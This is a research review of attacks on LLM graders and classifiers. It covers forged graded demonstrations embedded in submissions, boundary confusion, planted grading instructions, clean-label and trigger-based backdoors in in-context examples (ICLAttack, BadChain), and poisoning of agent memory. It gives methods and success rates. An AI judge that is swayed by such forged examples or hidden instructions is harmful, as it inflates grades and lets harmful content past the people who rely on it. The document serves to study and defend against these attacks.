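*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested a pattern similar to a set of forged examples with full marks. Six models of up to 8 billion parameters saw eight examples that all had the same label, then classified items whose correct label was the other one. Their accuracy was 12 per cent or less, compared with 51 to 86 per cent after a balanced set. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 42 per cent when seven of the eight labels were misleading and zero when all eight were. Adding a single correct example just before the test item raised accuracy from 0 to 100 per cent, but the same example at the start of the list had no effect. If judges behave like this, a run of identical top scores would be much more dangerous than the same number of inflated scores mixed with low ones.

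Liu sees these results as evidence against the hidden-task account, but they aren't decisive. When the examples were labelled with assorted nonsense words, the models put 42 to 67 per cent of their probability on those words and less than 0.2 per cent on the sensible answer. Liu argues that no coherent task fits random nonsense, so a model that infers tasks should have gone back to the ordinary meaning. Liu also argues that such a model should not work out the right answer in its middle layers and then override it, as one of the models did. But "answer with one of the words shown" is a task too, and a model could compute an ordinary classifier's answer and then give it little weight. The results do show that position matters, which the simple formula cannot express because it ignores order.

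These were base models, without instruction tuning. The loss shrank to 18 points in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with its normal chat format, and another instruction-tuned model showed the opposite pattern.

### What happens in judges

There is less direct evidence from judges. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) began the work in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* after noticing that adding one example of a 4-point response shifted a financial-advice judge's scores for other, unrelated responses. This fits a change in the judge's general standard better than a lookup of similar cases. However, they mention it only as their motivation and give no figures.

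Their experiments tested something similar by adding a reference answer marked as worth 5 points to the prompts of five judges, which changed between 35 and 49 per cent of the scores. The comparison prompt had no reference answer, so the answer's text may have caused much more of the change than its mark did. Judges are also unstable in general. Listing the same rubric from 5 down to 1, or in random order, changed 19 to 46 per cent of scores. For GPT-4o, the reference answer had about twice the effect of reordering the rubric, but for the small Qwen3-8B it sometimes had less effect than reordering.

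Song and colleagues compared examples with and without grades, and their results also suggest that judges use the scores and not just the format. None of these studies compared correct, random and consistently inflated scores on the same examples, which would test the rival predictions directly.

### Losing track of which text to grade

Examples can also change scores through boundary confusion, in which the judge misreads where the examples end and the submission begins. Unlike in the failures described so far, the judge's standard may be sound, but it applies that standard to the wrong text or repeats a score it should have ignored.

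The model reads the prompt as one stream. No parser enforces the boundaries between its parts, so the model has to infer them from headings, line breaks and phrases like "Score:". The theory of Xie and colleagues avoids this difficulty by assuming that a special token always marks the end of an example, though they acknowledge that a badly chosen, "adversarial" delimiter could look like part of the input. For LLM judges, the problem is that part of the input can look like a delimiter.

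In the forged-example attack by Li, Filippov and colleagues, the submission sat in the middle of the prompt, so the result resembled a normal grading prompt inside a larger one, with a series of answers given full marks followed by one without a mark. The model could treat the forged examples as the operator's and grade more leniently, credit the student with points made in one of the forged answers, or continue the run of full marks. All three raise the score, so the score alone cannot show which one happened.

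A judge's written reasons might help show whether boundary confusion or a shifted standard changed its score. Praise for an idea the student never mentioned suggests boundary confusion, while an accurate description followed by a generous score suggests a shifted standard. The number of examples could also help, because shifting the standard should take several, as in the toy case, while one convincing fake boundary might be enough to confuse the model. These are inferences from the two mechanisms, and a model's written explanations don't always reflect how it reached its answer.

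Li, Filippov and colleagues found a hint that models can use the surrounding text to learn where a boundary in a prompt lies. They measured how much attention Qwen3-4B paid to a planted instruction to give full marks. A notice before the student's answer, saying that what followed was data, not instructions, cut that attention by 54.5 per cent. Warnings after the answer cut it by about 28 and 32 per cent. The researchers suggest that the early notice worked better because it affected how the model first read the planted text. However, attention is only a rough measure of influence, and the test used a direct command rather than forged examples.

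Forged demonstrations can exploit either mechanism, but pool poisoning mainly has to shift the judge's standard. A judge that recognizes every boundary correctly will still learn from the poisoned examples.

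## What happens when a submission contains its own forged examples?

A submission that contains its own forged examples often gets a higher score. The main evidence comes from an experiment on LLM graders that Li, Filippov and colleagues at Michigan State University published in June 2026. It compared forged examples with two attacks that tell the grader to be generous.

### The Michigan State experiment

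The researchers collected 30 questions on artificial intelligence, chemistry, earth science and essay writing, with 100 real student answers to each. They graded the answers with three commercial models (GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) and two small open models (Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B). Each model graded every answer five times, and the results are averages over these runs.

The grading prompt contained the question, the student's answer, a reference answer and the rubric, in that order, but no genuine examples. The experiment therefore can't show how well forged examples would work alongside genuine ones like C1 to C3 in the sample prompt.

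The three attacks worked as follows:

- **Direct instructions.** The researchers wrote five short texts by hand. Some told the grader to give full marks, while others tried to replace the rubric, the question or the grader's role.
- **Refined instructions.** A second language model wrote an instruction, saw how it changed the scores of some practice answers, and revised it over several rounds. The practice answers belonged to other questions, and Gemini 3 Flash graded them.
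- **Forged demonstrations.** These were the 32 examples with full marks and approving reasons, each of which also included a question. In one of them the answer is blank, but the reason praises its account of how a certain neural network works.

The instructions came after the student's answer and the forged examples came before it, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the kind of attack from the effect of its position. Forged examples are also harder to hide. An instruction can be one sentence long, but 32 graded examples would be much longer than a typical short answer, and a teacher who opened the file would almost certainly notice them.

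### What counts as a success

The study uses two measures. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of answers that score higher with the attack than without it. The average score improvement (ASI) is the mean change in score divided by the range of the scale. Suppose a judge grades five answers from 0 to 3, first as the students wrote them and then with the attack added:

| Answer | Score before | Score after | Change |
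|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Three of the five scores rose, so the ASR is 60 per cent. The changes add up to 4 points, or 0.8 per answer. Dividing 0.8 by the range of 3 gives an ASI of about 0.27.

ASR counts small and large rises equally and ignores falls. ASI reflects the size and direction of each change, but a few very large gains can make up most of its value.

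Both measures depend on how many answers start with less than full marks. Answer 5 already has full marks, so no attack can raise its score. Without it, the ASR would be 75 per cent and the ASI 0.33. Direct instructions raised every one of Llama-3.1-8B's scores in all four subjects, which is possible only if none of the answers counted had full marks before the attack. Llama may grade harshly, or the study may have excluded answers that already had full marks.

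### Commands against examples

The table shows the ASR for each grader and attack, averaged over the four subjects, with the ASI in brackets.

| Grader | Direct instructions | Refined instructions | Forged demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 77% (0.23) | 28% (0.02) | 65% (0.10) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% (0.43) | 49% (0.15) | 60% (0.24) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% (−0.02) | 2% (−0.04) | 47% (0.14) |
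| Qwen3-4B | 60% (0.21) | 44% (0.14) | 85% (0.43) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% (0.61) | 62% (0.20) | 81% (0.36) |
| Average | 66% (0.29) | 37% (0.09) | 68% (0.25) |

The average attack success rate across all graders and attacks was 56.9 per cent. Li, Filippov and colleagues call forged examples the strongest of the three attacks, but these succeeded only slightly more often than direct instructions (67.7 per cent against 66.2), and direct instructions produced the larger average gain. Forged examples did better with only two of the five graders, Claude and Qwen. Across the four graders other than Claude, direct instructions succeeded 81 per cent of the time and forged examples 73 per cent.

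Claude's results are the strongest reason to worry about forged examples. Neither kind of instruction raised more than 9 per cent of the scores Claude gave in any subject, and some attempts lowered them. In chemistry, refined instructions lowered scores by an average of 0.075 of the range compared with the bare answers, a statistically significant fall. Forged examples, however, raised 72 per cent of Claude's scores for essays, 53 per cent for artificial intelligence and 44 per cent for earth science. They also raised 20 per cent of its chemistry scores, but chemistry was the only subject where the average gain was not statistically significant.

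The researchers suggest that commercial models resist familiar attacks because their developers have trained them to. A forged example looks like a record of earlier grading rather than a command, so a model trained to ignore commands inside a student's answer may not ignore it. The guard models in the same study also detected forged examples less reliably than commands.

Forged examples had attack success rates of 47 to 65 per cent on the three commercial graders and 81 and 85 per cent on the two open ones. Averaged over all three attacks, though, the commercial Gemini 3 Flash gave higher scores slightly more often than the small open model Qwen3-4B did.

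Automatic refinement made the instructions less effective. Even when the judge was Gemini 3 Flash, which had graded the practice answers, the refined instructions raised 49 per cent of scores, compared with 88 per cent for the handwritten ones. According to the researchers, the attacking model could not tell from a score alone why an attempt had failed, so it had little information to use in the next round.

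The effect also varied by subject. Forged examples raised essay scores most often, in 85 per cent of cases on average, and earth science scores least often, in 56 per cent. But the average gain was larger in earth science, at 0.30 of the score range compared with 0.24 for essays. Earth science answers whose scores rose gained at least two points out of four on average, which could turn a failing mark into a good one.

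### How much of this is noise?

A judge can score the same answer differently each time it grades it. The attack success rate (ASR) counts any rise in score as a success, so it can include rises the attack didn't cause. Grading the answers again without the attack and counting how many scores rise would control for this, but the Michigan State study doesn't report that figure.

If the same five answers were graded a second time with nothing added, they might score 1, 1, 0, 2 and 3. One score would have gone up and one down, so the ASR would be 20 per cent and the ASI zero, even without an attack.

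GPT-5-mini's results partly fit this pattern. Refined instructions "succeeded" on 22 to 31 per cent of the answers it graded in every subject, but the average gain was never more than 0.03 of the range and was statistically significant only for essays. Rises and falls must have nearly cancelled out. Noise would produce that result, but so would an attack that raised some marks and lowered others.

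Some of the successes were also very small. With forged examples, 92 per cent of GPT-5-mini's essay scores rose, but the average gain was only 0.128 of the range, or less than 0.4 of a point on a scale from 0 to 3. If every rise had been a full point, the average gain would have been at least 0.68, even if the other 8 per cent had all dropped from 3 to 0. Many of the rises must therefore have been fractions of a point, perhaps because the study compared averages over five gradings. Such averages shift a little by chance almost every time, and about half of those shifts would be upward.

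The main finding still holds despite this objection, because random rises and falls tend to cancel in the ASI, and forged examples produced a significant average gain in 18 of the 20 combinations of grader and subject. Claude's grading also seems fairly steady, since so few of its scores rose under the instruction attacks, although marks deducted for the instructions could have hidden some chance rises. Its 47 per cent is therefore probably mostly real. GPT-5-mini's 65 per cent may include much more noise, so its ASI of 0.10 is the better guide.

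In one of the two exceptions, Gemini 3 Flash's earth science scores rose by 33% of the scoring range under forged examples, but the increase was not statistically significant. A gain that large across 400 answers should have been significant by a wide margin, so this figure is probably based on far fewer answers.

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), a test of language models as reviewers of scientific papers, measures how often a planted instruction raises a paper's score, but only among papers that first scored below 8. This measure can easily mislead, because some of those papers scored low by chance and would score higher on a second grading without any attack. With GPT-4o-mini as the reviewer, scores rose for 96 per cent of such papers from one conference but only 26 per cent from another.

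*LongPIBench* (2026) tests planted instructions in long documents and includes the missing control, a measure of how often the model does what the attacker wants when there is no attack. In a paper-review task, one model did what the attacker wanted for 3 per cent of the papers without an attack and for all of them under each of six kinds of planted instruction, a difference too large to be noise.

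A second control would help with forged examples in particular. The Michigan State researchers did not test the same 32 answers with honest scores or with no scores, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the full marks and how much from the 32 extra questions and answers between the question and the student's own work. A gain from the full marks would mean that the grader's standard had shifted, while a gain from the extra text would point to boundary confusion.

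### When the classifier labels the wrong text

Boundary confusion alone can defeat a text classifier, even one with 32 genuine demonstrations in its prompt. In *ICL-Evader*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked language models used as binary classifiers to detect toxic comments, promotion of illicit goods and services, or negative film reviews. The attacker never queries the classifier and doesn't know how its prompt is laid out.

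The Template attack disguises harmful text as an already labelled example. The submission opens with, say, a toxic comment and what looks like its label, followed by a harmless comment with no label. If the model mistakes the first part for another of the operator's examples, it labels only the harmless comment and lets the whole submission through.

The forged label correctly calls the toxic comment toxic, and nothing in the submission encourages a laxer standard. This test therefore isolates boundary confusion much better than the Michigan State experiment, where every forged example also had an inflated score.

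ASR has a different meaning here. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier catches, and the study defines ASR as the fall in recall:

ASR = recall on the original texts − recall on the attacked texts

This measure doesn't count a harmful text as a success if the classifier would have missed it anyway. Its maximum is the starting recall, because recall can't fall below zero. The table gives all three figures as percentages.

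| Task | Model | Recall before | ASR | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | Llama 3.1 8B | 88.4 | 88.4 | 0 |
| Toxic comments | DeepSeek V3.1 | 84.0 | 82.2 | 1.8 |
| Illicit promotion | Llama 3.1 8B | 95.7 | 95.7 | 0 |
| Illicit promotion | DeepSeek V3.1 | 74.8 | 74.8 | 0 |
| Negative reviews | Llama 3.1 8B | 95.3 | 95.3 | 0 |
| Negative reviews | DeepSeek V3.1 | 97.9 | 87.9 | 10.0 |

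Llama missed every harmful text in all three tasks. DeepSeek also failed completely. Its 74.8 looks like the weakest result in the table only because the model caught just 74.8 per cent of the harmful texts without the forged examples.

These are the best settings from a search over many variants, so they somewhat overstate the attack's typical effect, at least for Llama. He, Huang and colleagues describe the attack as insensitive to the wording of the fake labels and separators, and their figures mostly support this. In 19 of 24 combinations of task, label names and separators, the attack cut Llama's recall by more than 90 per cent. Nearly all the exceptions were in illicit promotion, where the least effective combination cut recall by only 18 per cent.

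The study lists DeepSeek's scores under classifiers with 32 demonstrations but also reports that the model performed best with none, so it is unclear how many demonstrations DeepSeek had. The results from Llama, a much smaller model, are therefore the only firm evidence that genuine examples fail to protect the boundary.

One forged example was enough to produce these results, and using up to 16 made little difference, as expected if boundary confusion is the cause. The Michigan State researchers, whose attack also tries to shift the standard, think the number of forged examples matters more than their quality.

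Two other attacks in the same study help rule out simpler explanations. In one, the submission asserts that it is harmless. This cut Llama's recall on toxic comments by 69 points but DeepSeek's by only 8, even though DeepSeek fell for the Template attack. On illicit promotion, however, the same claim cut DeepSeek's recall by 60 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a similar split between commands and forged examples. In both cases, resistance to a direct claim or command gave little protection against text that imitated the structure of the prompt.

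The other attack, dilution, hides the harmful text among harmless texts without forging any labels. The Template attack also adds harmless text, but dilution does not seem to explain all of its success on toxic comments or illicit promotion. Adding 16 harmless comments cut DeepSeek's recall on toxic comments by 41 points, half as much as the Template attack did with a single forged example, and the gap was wider for illicit promotion. For film reviews, dilution worked at least as well as the Template attack, so the forged boundary may have added nothing in that task.

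A student would gain less from this attack than someone posting a toxic comment. The attack makes the grader score the appended text instead of the real answer, so the student would need to append a better answer, which they could simply have submitted. Someone posting a toxic comment only needs to append a harmless one, which is easy to find.

### Plain instructions and other graders

Most other tests of LLM judges have used commands rather than forged examples, but they still show how much the choice of model matters. *GradingAttack* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a role-play instruction on seven open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which had to mark maths and science answers as right or wrong. The attack's average success rate was between 38 and 49 per cent, depending on the dataset. It succeeded at most 8 per cent of the time on Qwen2.5-7B, which has had no instruction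 tuning, but 53 to 81 per cent of the time on the tuned version of the same model and at least 98 per cent of the time on the larger Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Instruction tuning seems to have made these models easier to hijack.

Those figures overstate what a student could do, because the instruction came after the whole grading prompt, where a student can't normally write. In one test with questions from China's college entrance exam, success fell from 49 per cent to between 15 and 30 per cent when the instruction was placed next to the student's answer. The attacker in this study also wants to flip the verdict, sometimes from right to wrong, so its success rates can't be compared with the Michigan State ones.

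Li, Zhou and colleagues also tried an in-context attack with one, three or five examples, the closest thing to a second test of forged demonstrations on graders. It was less effective overall than the role-play instruction. In the Michigan State study, 32 examples worked about as well as the instructions, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the contrast to the number of examples.

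Larger commercial models have been much harder to manipulate with hidden instructions. In *This is an Excellent Paper*, a Wharton School report, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in 72 student papers and 72 professional research papers. They scored each paper ten times under each condition, including a control with no instruction, for a total of about 40,000 gradings. Across Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, the instructions raised scores by an average of 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a point out of ten. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, gave nearly two points more.

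Even the strong models were sometimes vulnerable. A long, insistent instruction at the beginning or in the middle of a research paper raised Gemini 3 Pro's scores by more than 10 percentage points, but the same text at the end had no effect. GPT-4o mini was most vulnerable at the end. The frontier models' comments mentioned the hidden instruction in only 1.4 per cent of gradings, so a teacher reading them would seldom have learned that a student had tried to cheat.

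The operator's prompt matters as well. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) added a single command to real exam essays and used a grading prompt with no protection. Every essay's score rose, though most of the gains were small. Noise would have lowered some scores, so even the small gains look like a real effect.

The Wharton results may partly reflect model size. The Michigan State graders included GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, the lighter models in their families, and both readily followed planted instructions. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted planted instructions about as well as the Wharton models did, and it still raised nearly half its scores when submissions contained forged examples. Resistance to planted instructions is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe from forged examples.

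Tests on the newest judges do not settle what happens when a submission contains forged examples. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (November 2026) covers GPT-5.6, Claude Opus and several "decision models", which return a verdict without reasoning first. It added text aimed at the judge to wrong answers from two benchmarks. The text was a note claiming that someone had verified the answer, a plain assertion that it was correct, or an imitation of the operator's system message. The fake system message comes closest to forging a boundary. Against the model DReX-Max, it succeeded 5.1 per cent of the time when the judge picked the better answer and 21.7 per cent when the judge worked through a checklist, although the checklist made most of the more vulnerable models less susceptible to the verification note.

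None of the three texts was a graded example. But the same study found that adding fake citations to an answer changed about 30 per cent of verdicts for every judge that writes out its response, including Claude Opus with extended reasoning. A fake citation resembles a forged demonstration in that it is false evidence rather than an instruction to the judge.

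## What happens when the stored examples are altered?

Altered examples can make a model less accurate, teach it a hidden rule or make it more lenient. Most of the evidence comes from language models that classify texts, solve problems or write programs, rather than from judges. In the closest direct test on a judge, from November 2026, the researchers only varied how many examples showed an accepted answer and did not falsify any.

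### A judge with too many accepted examples

In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) used Llama 3.1 8B to judge another model's answers to questions about short videos. The judge received only text, and it accepted or rejected each answer by comparing it with a reference answer. Its prompt included four examples with verdicts. The researchers swapped the examples while keeping the answers the same, then compared the judge's verdicts with those of two people on 200 answers from each of two datasets. A second language model settled cases where the two people disagreed.

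| Verdicts in the four examples | Answers accepted, NExT-QA | Answers accepted, MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| One accepted, three rejected | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| Two and two, first set | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| Two and two, second set | 55.0% | 66.0% |
| Three accepted, one rejected | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human verdicts | 56.5% | 63.5% |

When three of the four examples were accepted answers, the judge's acceptance rate was about 30 percentage points above the human rate on NExT-QA and 20 points above it on MSVD-QA. Using three rejected examples instead had almost no effect. Many of the extra acceptances were mistakes. On NExT-QA, the judge wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected 7, compared with 33 and 30 when most of the examples were rejections. Someone who only chooses which genuine examples go into the prompt may be able to inflate scores, and an operator who rechecked the verdict stored with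 each example would find nothing wrong.

The evidence for this effect comes from a single set of four examples, though. Each set contained different questions, and the one with three acceptances also had more questions about the order of events. Ahmad and colleagues also cite prompts with only one example, where acceptance rates were 5 points higher on NExT-QA and 7 points higher on MSVD-QA when the example was an accepted one rather than a rejected one. But these are averages over two examples of each kind, and on NExT-QA one of the accepted examples gave a slightly lower acceptance rate than one of the rejected ones.

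It is also unclear why the effect went only one way. The researchers suggest that the judge already leaned towards accepting answers, so accepted examples pushed it further while rejected ones had to overcome the lean. With balanced examples, however, it accepted slightly fewer answers than the humans did in three cases out of four. The judge was also weak, disagreeing with the human verdict on 30 to 41 per cent of answers even with balanced examples, and a better one might be harder to sway.

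### Changing the wording and leaving the labels

Small changes to the wording of examples can do more harm than wrong labels, at least in text classifiers. In ICLPoison, the clean-label attack by He, Xu and colleagues, the attacker rewrites examples so that they disturb the model's hidden states as much as possible. The size of the disturbance is

D(x, x′) = min over layers l of ‖hₗ(x) − hₗ(x′)‖

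where x is the original example, x′ the altered one, and hₗ the hidden state of the prompt's last token at layer l, scaled to length 1. The attack looks for the x′ that makes D as large as possible.

Taking the minimum means only the least affected layer counts. Suppose a model has three layers, and one rewrite moves their hidden states by 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 while another moves them by 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. The attack selects the second because its smallest change is 0.3, compared with 0.1 for the first. The researchers chose this measure after finding that noise in every layer did more damage than noise in one.

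They tried replacing words with near-synonyms, replacing single characters, and adding a few tokens at the end. Each example could have at most five changes. The table shows accuracy in per cent with clean examples and with every example in the pool altered by the most harmful of the three kinds of change.

| Task (number of classes) | Llama2-7B | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical or not (2) | 63.8 → 13.6 | 75.6 → 58.1 | 85.8 → 69.6 |
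| Film reviews (2) | 88.6 → 18.5 | 93.8 → 74.2 | 95.1 → 81.5 |
| Emotions in tweets (4) | 73.1 → 11.9 | 73.8 → 61.3 | 84.9 → 78.1 |
| Mood of poems (3) | 62.9 → 17.2 | 51.4 → 39.7 | 72.4 → 56.7 |
| News topics (4) | 73.2 → 11.9 | 85.6 → 69.4 | 90.4 → 83.1 |

Averaged over all tasks and all three kinds of change, GPT-4's performance fell by about 10 percentage points. It fell by only about 4 with random labels, so an operator who checked only the labels would miss changes to the texts, which do more harm.

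The attacker is assumed not to know which model the operator uses. The GPT results meet this condition because the researchers prepared the altered examples on Llama2-7B and then tested them on the GPT models. The Llama2-7B results violate it because the researchers prepared the attack on the same model they targeted. Examples prepared on Llama2-7B also work against other open models, cutting their accuracy on film reviews by more than 30 per cent, but the largest losses in the table depend on knowing the target model, which an outsider may not.

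Llama2-7B's drops in accuracy are also suspiciously large. It scored 18.5 per cent on film reviews, where guessing between the two classes would give 50 per cent. It seems more likely that the model often gave answers that were not valid labels than that the altered examples led it to reverse its answers, which is hard to explain when every label was correct. If so, a judge that can output only the numbers 1 to 5 would avoid part of this damage.

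An attacker would rarely control the whole pool of examples. With 10 per cent of the examples altered, Llama2-7B's accuracy on film reviews fell by more than 7 per cent, and with 20 per cent altered it fell by 15 per cent. Each prompt contained five examples drawn at random, so when 10 per cent were altered, about 41 per cent of prompts had at least one altered example, and most of those had only one.

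### Planting a trigger

ICLPoison makes a model worse at everything, so it is little use to an attacker who wants a particular result. A backdoor is more selective. Attackers usually plant one by poisoning the model's training data, as *BadJudge* (2025) did with judges, but in *Universal Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024) did so using only the prompt.

ICLAttack adds the same harmless-looking sentence to several examples of one class, such as negative film reviews. All the labels stay correct. When a new review contains the sentence, the model tends to label it negative, even if it is full of praise. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of texts from other classes that the model puts in the attacker's class once they contain the sentence.

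Zhao, Jia and colleagues tested models with 1.3 to 180 billion parameters on film reviews, offensive tweets and news topics. For OPT models with up to 30 billion parameters, the attack success rate (ASR) was 85 to 99.8 per cent on film reviews, 100 per cent on tweets and 91 to 99 per cent on news. Larger models were no safer, with an ASR on film reviews of 98 per cent for OPT-66B and 87 per cent for Falcon-180B. Accuracy on ordinary reviews barely changed.

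The results for tweets are less impressive than they look. The OPT models classified only 72 to 77 per cent of tweets correctly without any attack, and some of their mistakes probably already favoured the attacker's class, which the ASR counts as successes. Film reviews are a fairer test, because most of the models classified about 90 per cent of them correctly before the attack.

The attack success rate depended on the number of poisoned examples and the position of the sentence. It stayed above 90 per cent with more than four poisoned examples. On OPT-6.7B, it was 99.8 per cent when the sentence came at the end of the examples and the new review, 36 per cent when it came at the beginning, and 20 per cent when its position was random.

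A second version uses the wording of the prompt around each review as the trigger, so the attacker doesn't have to change the new review. It worked about as well, but the attacker must control the prompt template, and anyone with that much access to a judge could probably rewrite its instructions.

*ICLShield* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) explains backdoors of this kind as a competition between two hidden tasks, the real one and the attacker's. As in the toy case of the strict and lenient graders, their odds depend on how well each predicts the labels in the examples. This explanation works when the examples have wrong labels, because only the attacker's task predicts those labels. It explains ICLAttack less easily, because both tasks predict the label "negative" for a negative review with an extra sentence, so the example should hardly shift the odds. The result would be easier to explain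 if the LLM finds the most similar examples and copies their labels, as in the circuit that Gao and Gao traced.

The competition account suggests that honest examples give less protection against a backdoor than against general leniency. In the toy case, each strict example cancelled an over-generous one. But a judge with a backdoor grades ordinary answers normally, so ordinary examples fit the hidden rule almost as well as they fit the real standard.

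### Backdoors in programs and written reasoning

Attacks that work on classifiers are much less effective on harder tasks. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks*, poisoned the examples shown to GPT-3.5-turbo when it wrote programs to control robots or process images. The planted defect worked only if the request contained a trigger word and the scene contained a trigger object. The researchers adapted ICLAttack to six such tasks, and the resulting programs carried out the attacker's action in 53 to 70 per cent of cases. The model also wrote defective programs for 25 to 60 per cent of requests without the trigger word, so the backdoor was not well hidden.

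Their own method did better, with success rates of 83 to 93 per cent, and 7 to 11 per cent of requests without the trigger word resulted in defective programs. It used eight examples, half of them poisoned. An LLM judge assessed the programs generated from the examples, and other language models used its feedback to reword the examples over several rounds.

The judge's feedback accounted for most of the improvement. Without it, success on a task about pairs of images fell from 90.5 per cent to 24.8 per cent, little better than with unrefined examples. Removing the step-by-step reasoning about the revisions had a smaller effect, lowering success to 78.4 per cent. These results show that a few carelessly poisoned examples may achieve little in a complex task, and that automatic feedback can make poisoned examples much more effective, but they don't measure how easily a judge is fooled.

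An attacker can also alter the reasoning written into the examples. In *BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), the poisoned examples contain a trigger and an extra step of reasoning that leads to a wrong answer. For arithmetic problems, the extra step multiplied the correct answer by 2.1, and for multiple-choice questions it moved the answer one letter along. An attack counted as successful if the response followed the extra step. The average success rate over six sets of problems was 97.0 per cent for GPT-4, 87.1 for PaLM2, 85.1 for GPT-3.5 and 76.6 for Llama2. Two simpler attacks without such a step never exceeded 18.3 per cent.

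GPT-4 was the most vulnerable of the four models to BadChain, although it lost much less accuracy than smaller models under ICLPoison. ICLPoison distorts the wording of the examples, which mainly makes them harder to read, and a capable model can often cope with that. BadChain inserts a false reasoning step that the model must understand and apply to a new problem, which a capable model does better. A stronger judge may therefore resist one kind of poisoning better but be more vulnerable to another.

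### Getting a bad example retrieved

Research on poisoned retrieval mostly concerns agents, which are language models that carry out tasks and store records of their work for later use. A stored record guides the agent much as a demonstration guides a judge. Some attacks, such as AgentPoison, require direct access to the store, but others only need the agent to do its normal work:

- In *MemoryGraft* (2025), the attacker places false accounts of successful work in a file that the agent reads. The agent stores them and may retrieve them during ordinary later tasks.
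- In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025), the attacker only sends queries. The agent's responses to them become false records, which can mislead other users.
- In *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026), each stored record looks harmless by itself, and the harm comes from the combination.

A grading system would be open to the query-only attack if it saved its own grades as examples without a human check. Even if teachers set the scores, students still supply the texts, and ICLAttack suggests that altering the texts could be enough for an attack. Several students could end good answers with the same odd sentence and earn the full marks they deserve. If those answers entered the example pool, a weak answer with the same ending might later receive a higher score, especially if the system retrieves similar examples. None of these studies tested this on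 a grader.

The combined attack has a closer parallel in judging. In the experiment by Ahmad and colleagues, each accepted example was unremarkable, and the inflated scores seem to have come from the mix of examples. A reviewer who checked examples one at a time would miss both problems.

*MemForm* (2026), a set of tests for poisoned agent memory, defines a successful attack more strictly than most of this research does. It counts only questions on which the agent behaves correctly both without any memory and with clean memory, so the agent's ordinary mistakes don't count as successful attacks. The same rule would suit tests on judges, whose scores vary a good deal even without an attack.

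### What would carry over to a judge

None of these studies gave a grader stored examples with deliberately wrong scores, so the conclusion about judges is partly an inference. Numeric scores probably make a judge easier to manipulate than a classifier, because a student may need only one more point.

Li, Dou and colleagues directly tested how a marked example affects numeric scores. They added a reference answer marked 1, 2, 3 or 4 to the prompts of judges that scored from 1 to 5. DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models then tended to give other answers a similar score. This happened even though one language model had written each reference answer to fit its mark and another had checked it. A reference answer marked 5 distorted the scores less and brought them closer to human scores.

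Low-marked examples can therefore pull scores down, although examples of rejected answers did not do so in Ahmad and colleagues' experiment. The two studies used different models, tasks and scales, so whether scores are easier to raise or to lower may vary between judges.

In theory, a single example could change a model's numerical prediction by any amount. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) proves that one added example can force any prediction from a very simple model that has learned to fit linear relationships. Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line to data, is similarly vulnerable, because one extreme point can pull the line towards it. A grading scale rules out the crudest version of this attack, because a stored score far outside the scale would be easy to spot.

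The shifts in both direct tests occurred even though the prompts included a rubric. Li, Dou and colleagues' prompts described what each score from 1 to 5 meant, and Ahmad and colleagues' prompts defined what counted as a match. A rubric should still limit the effect of bad examples, and the classifiers had nothing comparable. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) relies mainly on the rubric and uses a few graded answers only for light calibration, which ought to leave less room for tampering.

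Examples with written reasons may be more dangerous than bare scores, because a false reason can change how the judge interprets the rubric. In the sample prompt, if a demonstration's reason gave the conduction point for any mention of heat, the judge would credit the doubtful phrase "pulls the heat out of you quicker" and every later answer that mentioned heat. BadChain makes this plausible, but it tested problems with definite answers, where a planted step has to override correct reasoning, and there is less to override when a judge is deciding a borderline case.

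An attacker would also need less access to backdoor an LLM judge. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) points out that attacks like BadChain require the attacker to intervene while the model is in use, for instance by intercepting a user's input or supplying the examples. BadChain's attacker has to both poison the examples and add the trigger to someone else's question. A student attacking an LLM grader can put the trigger in their own submission, so they would only need to poison the examples.

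One poisoned example can affect thousands of submissions. If the acceptance rate of a judge with a fixed prompt rose by 30 percentage points, as on NExT-QA, the judge would pass about 3,000 more answers in every 10,000, roughly half of them wrongly. If examples were selected at random for each prompt, a poisoned example that appeared in 5 per cent of prompts would affect the grading of about 500 answers in every 10,000.

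A change that raises everyone's score equally leaves the ranking the same, so it matters most when there is a pass mark or when someone compares the scores with older ones. An attacker who wants an advantage over others needs a trigger, or an example that the system retrieves only for certain submissions. Zhao, Silva and Poulsen suggest letting students appeal against grading mistakes, but appeals would probably reveal little of this tampering, because few students would appeal against a mark that was too high.

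## How much do the number and quality of the examples matter?

A single forged example can defeat a text classifier, and a single marked example can change a judge's scores. More examples usually strengthen the effect, but each tends to add less than the one before. There is almost no data on how the number of forged examples affects a judge, and even less on how good the forgeries have to be.

### The claim that quantity matters most

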